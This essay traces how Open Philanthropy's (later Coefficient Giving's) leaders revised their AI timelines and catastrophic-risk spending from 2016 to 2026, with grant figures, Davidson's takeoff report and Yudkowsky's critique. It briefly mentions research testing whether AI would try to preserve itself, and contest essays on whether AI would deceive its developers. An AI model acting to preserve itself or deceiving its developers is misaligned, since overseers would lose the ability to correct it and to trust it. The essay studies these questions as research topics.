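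## What did Open Philanthropy's leaders believe, and why did they change their spending?

Between 2016 and 2026, Open Philanthropy's leaders came to expect transformative AI sooner. They wrote a good deal about when it might arrive but almost nothing about how long takeoff would last. After a review that began in late 2022, they decided to spend more on catastrophic risks, but most of the reasons they published were about money. Dustin Moskovitz mentioned shorter timelines in a forum comment in early 2023, but they did not become an official reason for giving faster until 2026.

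### At least 10% by 2036

Holden Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and said his views on the cause were fairly representative of those of the staff working on it. Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as its own, while acknowledging that it was very contentious.

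Because 10% was a minimum, we can't infer from it when Karnofsky thought transformative AI would most likely arrive. A one-in-ten chance of such a large change could justify an AI programme even if the most likely date was much later. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036, so at least one senior researcher had substantially changed her forecast before Davidson published anything on takeoff.

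### A budget to last 20 to 50 years

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. The fund had quickly become a major supporter of work on catastrophic risks, and many of its grantees now needed other funding. Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about half during the year. Karnofsky paused most new grants in the "longtermist" portfolio, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community.

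Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, how he had set a new standard for grants. Staff ranked nearly all the portfolio's grants from the previous 18 months, roughly by value for money. He divided the list into tiers and calculated what it would cost to fund each tier and everything above it. His best guess was that 55% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in that period would have met the new standard.

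To decide how much it could afford, he asked what annual spending would use up the portfolio's capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would use it up in 50. Under his new policy, spending could double before reaching the 20-year rate, which implies that it started at about 4%.

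Those are long horizons for a funder worried about AI arriving soon. In Davidson's main simulation, full automation had about an even chance of arriving before a 20-year budget ran out. By Karnofsky's formula, using up the capital in ten years would require spending about 13% a year. That is close to the rate Cook and Corlouer recommended for a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2040.

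Karnofsky called the exercise messy and expected to improve on it. He would have preferred to estimate how much good each dollar does, now and in the future, and fund any grant that did more good per dollar than the worst one he would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never got recommendations he trusted enough to follow over his informal judgment. So he based the budget on how long the money should last, with no explicit forecast of AI.

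### Karnofsky's leave and Moskovitz's comment

Three weeks later Karnofsky announced that he was taking leave to work directly on AI safety, beginning with standards that AI companies might agree to follow. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023), he wrote that transformative AI could arrive soon, "possibly even within the decade". He didn't think this was more than 50% likely, but it was too likely for his comfort. That description would fit an estimate of 15% as well as one of 45%.

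He had other reasons for leaving. He had always wanted to build organisations that could do well without him, and since 2018 he had been talking with Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and his co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, about how to hand over Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked whether his timelines had shortened, he replied that the move was due partly to timelines, partly to the opportunities he saw and partly to Open Philanthropy's stage of development. He had told staff about the move on 20 January, three days before Davidson's draft became public, although as co-head he could easily have seen the work earlier.

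(Karnofsky also had a conflict of interest, which he discussed under the post. His wife was president and co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that safety standards would affect.)

The leave became permanent. Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* page dates his departure to April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he would stay on the board, at least for now.

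Berger had spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy on global health and wellbeing, so a reader of the February announcement asked whether longtermist spending might now fall. Moskovitz answered on 25 February that he expected it to rise. He thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), both because FTX's fund was gone and because he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years". He believed this "even without longtermism math" (without counting the lives of future generations). He added that the portfolio hadn't spent its full theoretical budget the year before.

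This comment is the best early evidence that timelines affected Open Philanthropy's spending. Most of the money was his and Tuna's, and he described his view as "mostly shared" among the four people who made such decisions together. But he named no date for transformative AI, and he had changed his mind over about five years, most of them before Davidson's draft came out.

Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed widely about how soon AGI would arrive. In March, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays that might change the organisation's views on questions including the chance of AGI by the start of 2043. It defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. According to Open Philanthropy, the judges, who came from both the global health and the longtermist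 teams, put that chance at anything from about 10% to about 45%. Davidson's main simulation gave a similar milestone of his own close to a 50% chance by then, slightly above the highest judge's estimate.

Open Philanthropy also told entrants that its published work on AI, including Davidson's, broadly represented the judges' views. This is the closest it came to officially endorsing his research, but the endorsement is weak because the statement covers years of writing by several people and the judges were anonymous.

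### Why catastrophic risks got more money

Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animal welfare, and 30% to the longtermist portfolio. In May 2023, Berger announced in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organisation was reconsidering this split. He wrote that the longtermist programmes could now make good use of more money, and that the fall in assets had made it harder to fund one portfolio without taking from the other. He didn't mention AI timelines. He listed Davidson's report among staff publications, along with work on electricity shortages and on schooling in Indonesia.

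In March 2024 Berger, by then sole chief executive, announced that Open Philanthropy would try to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years. This was its new name for the longtermist portfolio. It would keep the higher standard for grants it had adopted after FTX collapsed, and would spend the extra money only if it found grants that met that standard. Berger (2024) gave three reasons for favouring work on these risks in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

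One reason was the fall in assets. A funder with less money has to raise its standard for grants, but Berger thought global health should bear most of the cuts. Grants in global health tend to be about equally cost-effective, so a small rise in the standard rules out many of them. Grants for catastrophic risks vary much more, with some far above the standard and others far below it, so the same rise affects fewer of them.

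The loss of FTX's fund was another reason. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and its collapse cut the total that Berger expected philanthropists to spend in the field by more than half. He assumed that returns are logarithmic, which means that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, so an extra dollar does twice as much good in a field with $10 billion as in one with $20 billion. On this assumption, the collapse more than doubled the value of Open Philanthropy's next grant, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

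Berger considered his remaining reason, the surge of interest in AI, more complicated. The press now covered AI risk, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it. New laws, summits and government safety institutes suggested that funders could achieve more than before. Berger had also come to see the stakes as higher, expecting "more transformative outcomes from AI", while some of his colleagues were less surprised by recent breakthroughs because they had already thought them likely.

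That belief is about how much AI will change the world, not when or how quickly. The only timeframe he gave for the vast impact he expected was "the next few decades", which is equally consistent with Davidson's median of 2043 and with 2060.

Grants for catastrophic risks had barely risen by then. They had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff had only doubled, so Open Philanthropy concentrated on hiring in 2023. Berger estimated that the supply of good enough projects had been growing by about 50% a year, though he saw signs that the growth was slowing. Open Philanthropy also reduced its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. Berger planned to revisit the split before the end of 2026.

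### Should the money go out faster?

A year later, Berger said AI timelines had "seemingly shortened". In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) said a central, open question was whether to advise Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, to spend significantly faster. That depended partly on whether his staff could find enough projects that could use the money well and quickly. Cotra had moved from making technical safety grants to tracking AI progress and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years.

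Berger was sure that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its funding for technical safety research, to which it committed about $50 million in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior specialists and disappointing results from earlier grants, which had made the work look less promising than it had become. With more capable models, researchers could now test old predictions, such as that AI would try to preserve itself, and try out countermeasures.

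This argument for spending more rests on what models could already do, so it would still hold if the expected date of transformative AI hadn't changed. It also lends some support to the case for waiting, because the grants that disappointed came earlier, when researchers had less capable systems to study.

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme that October, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) announced the new name but no change in priorities. The update called "the coming years and decades" a uniquely important period, a slightly nearer horizon than Berger's in 2024, though one phrase is weak evidence of a change in view.

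### A billion dollars in a year

Berger was more candid about his own forecasts in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He admitted that people with short AGI timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and it had not, so he now saw continued fast progress as the default. (In a footnote, he warned that this sort of extrapolation is exactly what can drive bubbles.)

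He still gave no date. Coefficient Giving was making grants to prepare for many possible futures, although Claire Zabel, one of its longest-serving AI grantmakers, was building a team to prepare for short timelines. Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time helping start organisations that could use large sums later.

It did rise dramatically. The table shows what Berger and Coefficient Giving have reported.

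| Year | All causes | AI safety, security and field-building | Technical AI safety research | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $400 million | not given | not given | not given |
| 2022 | over $650 million | not given | not given | not given |
| 2023 | over $750 million | not given | not given | not given |
| 2024 | about $700 million or less | $168 million | $46 million | $30 million |
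| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | not given | on track for over $1 billion | not given | over $150 million by about September |

The 2024 total is inferred from Berger's remark that giving grew by over 50% in 2025. The 2025 total includes more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The wider AI figure presumably includes the technical research, but it is unclear whether it also includes grants for AI policy.

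AI and biosecurity grants together rose from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The largest increases came well after the reallocation Berger announced in 2024, and his colleagues gave different reasons for them.

Coefficient Giving linked its timelines to a change in its grantmaking in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post advertising for more grantmakers. It wrote that "[a]s our AI timelines shorten", staff had put more effort into finding founders for new organisations, because many important gaps had attracted no good applications. Finding founders takes much more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants that year, but without more grantmakers,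 some of the available money would go unused.

Coefficient Giving gave a fuller explanation around September, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants, a role that Emily Oehlsen took on in March 2025, wrote that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and that her own timelines had shortened too. She cited four observations of existing AI: rapid gains in its abilities, the rise of agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of the technology. She was still uncertain, and thought most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI were a long way off.

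Her other reason was that new donors might soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a large donation well, so a grant today does more good than the same grant in two years. According to Berger's letter, the AI boom is a likely source of this money.

It's hard to say how much of the increase each reason explains. Some of the growth in AI grants would probably have happened even if nobody's timelines had changed. Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, citing the same expectation of new donors, and AI timelines are not an obvious reason to fund malaria prevention. When Tuna talked to Stanford PACS about moving faster to spend down the couple's resources, she was discussing lead poisoning, which she regretted not tackling sooner.

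The urgency is clearer in how Coefficient Giving approves grants. A typical grant now needs only one person besides its main investigator to agree. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. They also approved Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

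### Takeoff speed was not among the stated reasons

In these reviews and announcements, no leader gave the length of takeoff as a reason for changing the budget or attributed a decision to Davidson's report. In the 2026 letter, Berger wrote that Davidson, Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, another researcher on AI strategy, had all left in 2025. He said that he and the organisation had benefited a huge amount from their work, but didn't say which work or how.

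In the same passage he described a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan. He wanted researchers who could turn outside work on AI strategy into decisions about grants, and he was considering rebuilding a team to do it. Davidson's report could easily be an example of this gap, since a grantmaker can't tell from a three-year median which organisation to fund.

In a request for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving listed "takeoff speeds and timelines" among the topics it wanted to fund. The May 2026 hiring post also comes close to describing a fast takeoff when it says that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all of AI research within a year or two, and then to rapidly automate thousands of other important tasks and jobs. But this describes what company staff believed, and the post gives shorter timelines as the reason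 for changing the grants.

Quick approvals and a team preparing for short timelines would be as useful in a fast takeoff as they would be if transformative AI were close but takeoff took ten years, so they aren't evidence of which the leaders expected. In Davidson's model, if AGI needs less compute, timelines are shorter and takeoff is faster. None of Moskovitz, Berger and Oehlsen publicly connected the two, but annual reviews also have to cover malaria, housing and chicken farming, so a leader who often thought about takeoff might still have left it out.

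## Did the report or its critics change the funder's view?

While working on the report, Davidson became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2060, and his critics persuaded him to change at least one of its numbers. It is much harder to show that Davidson or his critics changed how Open Philanthropy spent its money.

### The model is older than ChatGPT

The excitement over ChatGPT does not seem to have prompted Davidson's report, although he released his draft less than eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to someone who worked on the engineering of the model, Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. He then spent about a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how robust the results were, and he had an almost final report well before ChatGPT.

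This is one person's recollection, but it fits other recollections. Open Philanthropy's long research reports usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. Davidson had published his two previous reports in March and June 2021, which left him time to build a spreadsheet by December.

If the recollection is right, ChatGPT can't have given Davidson his central argument, and Open Philanthropy's leaders can't have commissioned the work to justify a view they formed after seeing ChatGPT. A more cynical theory is that they held the report back until it was respectable to expect AGI soon. One commenter thought two months was far too short for that, because senior staff would have had to notice the change in public opinion, drop their old policy and tell everyone else, and someone would still have had to polish the report and get it approved. That is a good argument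 against a change of policy, but they could still have simply chosen when to post a draft that was nearly ready.

The dates don't show when the leaders learned of the results. They could have seen a version at any time after December 2021, so the results could have influenced them long before the public draft. In February 2023, Moskovitz said his timelines had shortened over about five years. The spreadsheet could have contributed, but it existed for only about the last 14 months of that period.

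### Who read it, and what they did next

Davidson thanks Karnofsky, Cotra and Luke Muehlhauser for feedback. Karnofsky was co-head of the organisation, Cotra later made grants for technical safety research, and Muehlhauser was the program officer for AI governance and policy, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. So people with power over AI strategy knew the argument. We can't infer that they agreed with it, since Davidson also thanks Yudkowsky.

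In her August 2022 reassessment, Cotra credited Davidson with developing one of the lesser reasons for her shorter timelines. This is the clearest sign of influence on a colleague.

Davidson's change of mind is hard to attribute to the model. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, a 2023 interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at close to 20%, up from a bit above 10% about a year earlier. Sufficiently capable AI now seemed to him more likely by 2070, and likely enough within 20 years that people would have less time to prepare. His model supports both points, but he already had the spreadsheet when he made the lower estimate, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two estimates.

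Good Ventures features the 80,000 Hours interview on its website. The site quotes Davidson saying that AI could easily go from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in a single year, which is faster than his published median. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Moskovitz or Tuna believed.

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy included the report in a list of key writings on AI by current and former staff. It is one of five works in the section on AI timelines and the only one written after 2021. The introduction advises readers to prioritize newer work, which amounts to a mild recommendation of the report. It also says that Open Philanthropy has no institutional view on AI and that its program staff often disagree.

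Nobody on the funder's staff appears to have publicly cited the report to explain a grant or a budget. Even a funder who accepted all of it might not have spent faster. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. One reason to wait is that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously might expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. Coefficient Giving instead sharply increased its AI grants in 2026.

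### What Davidson changed for his critics

Nate Soares influenced the report with an argument about chimpanzees and humans, which led Davidson to double his probability of a large jump near human level.

Davidson also reran the whole simulation with a much lower training requirement, because some people thought his median of 1e36 FLOP was too high. He doesn't name them, but Kokotajlo, another of the people he thanks, is an obvious candidate. Davidson published both sets of results and kept 1e36 as his median.

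Davidson describes the report partly as a reply to Christiano and partly as a quantitative version of Yudkowsky's earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thinks that paper gave reasons to expect accelerating growth after AGI but didn't try to ground them in data or make numerical predictions.

Yudkowsky influenced the question Davidson asked more than the method he used. In 2021 Yudkowsky had argued against using biological anchors, but Davidson still started from Cotra's anchor-based estimates and raised them. Davidson also thanks Ege Erdil but doesn't attribute any particular change to him.

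### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people who knew Open Philanthropy's history to correct his account of it. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that two bad estimates had controlled its funding: a median of more than 30 years until AGI, and a less than 10% chance that AI would ruin humanity. He also accused Open Philanthropy of promoting these views at the expense of saner ones. His main examples were Cotra's Bio Anchors and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that both were representative, and that his institute's chances of a grant would depend on roughly those views.

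He set a demanding test for any defence, asking for cases from before ChatGPT in which people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or in which Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He wouldn't count private debate or forum posts by mid-level employees.

Davidson's report narrowly fails this test because Open Philanthropy published it after ChatGPT came out, although he had done most of the work before then and its median of 2043 was only 20 years away. Cotra's reassessment came out in time, but it was a post about her personal views. Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. That is strong evidence against the charge about low risk estimates, although it comes from the end of the period.

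In the most direct reply, a commenter said that many staff at the time had expected AI in less than 30 years and put the risk above 10%. According to the commenter, many also thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came soon and was likely to be misaligned, so most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at those scenarios. The commenter was unsure how to measure this. Yudkowsky answered that grantees tell a doubtful funder what it wants to hear, and that the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good.

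Both of them could be partly right, because choosing projects is a separate decision from choosing how fast to spend. Staff could have picked grants that would be useful if AI came soon while the total budget still reflected a longer wait. Karnofsky's January 2023 budget seems to fit this pattern, since he based it on making the money last 20 to 50 years.

Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. They took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that attitude was common, the funder was more alarmed in private than in its publications. That would weaken Yudkowsky's claim about who controlled the money but strengthen his claim about what Open Philanthropy promoted.

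He had also blamed effective altruists at Oxford. Toby Ord replied with results from a 2017 exercise in which he and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. MacAskill, who said his own timelines had been wrong, remembered people around Open Philanthropy generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. The 2017 results are good evidence of views at Oxford, but the researchers there didn't control Open Philanthropy's grants.

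Matthew Barnett, another commenter, defended the 2050 estimate. Cotra was forecasting AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for AI that capable, and his own median was around 2045.

Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as sincere attempts to work out the truth in public, and valued them even where he disagreed. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to stop beliefs about AI from drifting towards whatever suits one's funders and friends.

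### Were other forecasters any better?

One defender compared the forecasts in Bio Anchors with those of superforecasters. In 2020 Cotra predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. The tournament's subject experts first gave much higher figures but lowered them after discussion.

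A rough calculation suggests Cotra was much closer. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5e26 FLOP, or about 140 million hours on a chip that performs 1e15 operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $280 million, or $700 million if the chips averaged 40% of full speed. Both figures are far above what the superforecasters expected even for 2030.

This shows that Open Philanthropy was less wrong about spending than many outsiders. It doesn't show that the 2050 date was right, because that date also depends on how much compute transformative AI needs and how fast algorithms improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the growth of effective compute, as Yudkowsky had said to expect.

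### What the contest rewarded

Yudkowsky also objected to the AI Worldviews Contest, in which Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its beliefs. He said all the money had predictably gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, first described it in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022), nine days before ChatGPT came out. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe from losing control of AGI. Under Open Philanthropy's rules, two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs about either question, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

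Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that the contest drew 135 entries and that six winners shared $225,000. Only one winning entry was about timelines. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a $50,000 first prize for arguing that investors in financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. They reasoned that if investors thought AI would soon make everyone rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. Rates hadn't, so they concluded that either investors were badly wrong or AGI was not close.

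Several readers found the first possibility easy to believe. Daniel Eth, who later worked with Davidson, pointed out that, until a few months earlier, hardly anyone outside AI labs and a few small communities had taken AGI seriously.

The other five winning essays were about risk. They included essays arguing that AI is very unlikely to deceive its developers by default and that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Quintin Pope's essay, which won the other first prize, also bears on takeoff. It argued that humans' abilities rose suddenly because of features of evolution that AI development doesn't share. So Open Philanthropy's judges rewarded an argument against the kind of evidence Soares had used to shift Davidson's view. But Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays.

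So Yudkowsky was right about which way the prizes leaned, although they more clearly favored doubts about risk than long timelines. Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which argued that corrections to Bio Anchors should shorten timelines, won nothing. Neither did the entry by Ted Sanders, who had argued that AGI wasn't coming soon and was disappointed that the judges seemed more interested in risk. Matt Beard, who cited Davidson as an example of people reasoning about future AI from too little data, also won nothing.

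Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's forecasts badly underestimated training costs. The tournament also covered other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

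In the December 2025 thread, a commenter argued that forecasters biased towards Open Philanthropy's views would have predicted faster progress, because its staff expected it. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might have let the forecasters know it wanted them to disagree by arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. The commenter's point counts against the idea that the forecasters simply echoed the funder's views, but not against the possibility Yudkowsky raised. Neither explained why Open Philanthropy gave the prize to this challenge rather than to one from people who expected AGI sooner.

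### Did the judges change their minds?

When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the winning essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that they were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff, since the contest was meant to attract challenges to the staff's views.

But no judge put the chance of AGI by 2043 above about 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. An essay arguing for 90% on either question would have challenged all of them. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or clarified an important disagreement, but got no answer under the post. Schukraft's remark was about the group, so individual judges may still have changed their minds.

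Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because, Schukraft explained, the aim was to change the staff's thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent. He recognised that staff might miss a good point from someone with a radically different worldview because they were less used to that way of arguing. He was working on a separate project with people who disagreed with the staff about AI risk, to find out which future developments should change each side's mind.

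Over the next three years, Open Philanthropy's leaders came to expect transformative AI sooner, although the only prize-winning essay on timelines had argued that it was further away. In 2026, Berger conceded that people with short timelines had forecast better than he had. He credited their track record and didn't say that any particular argument had persuaded him.
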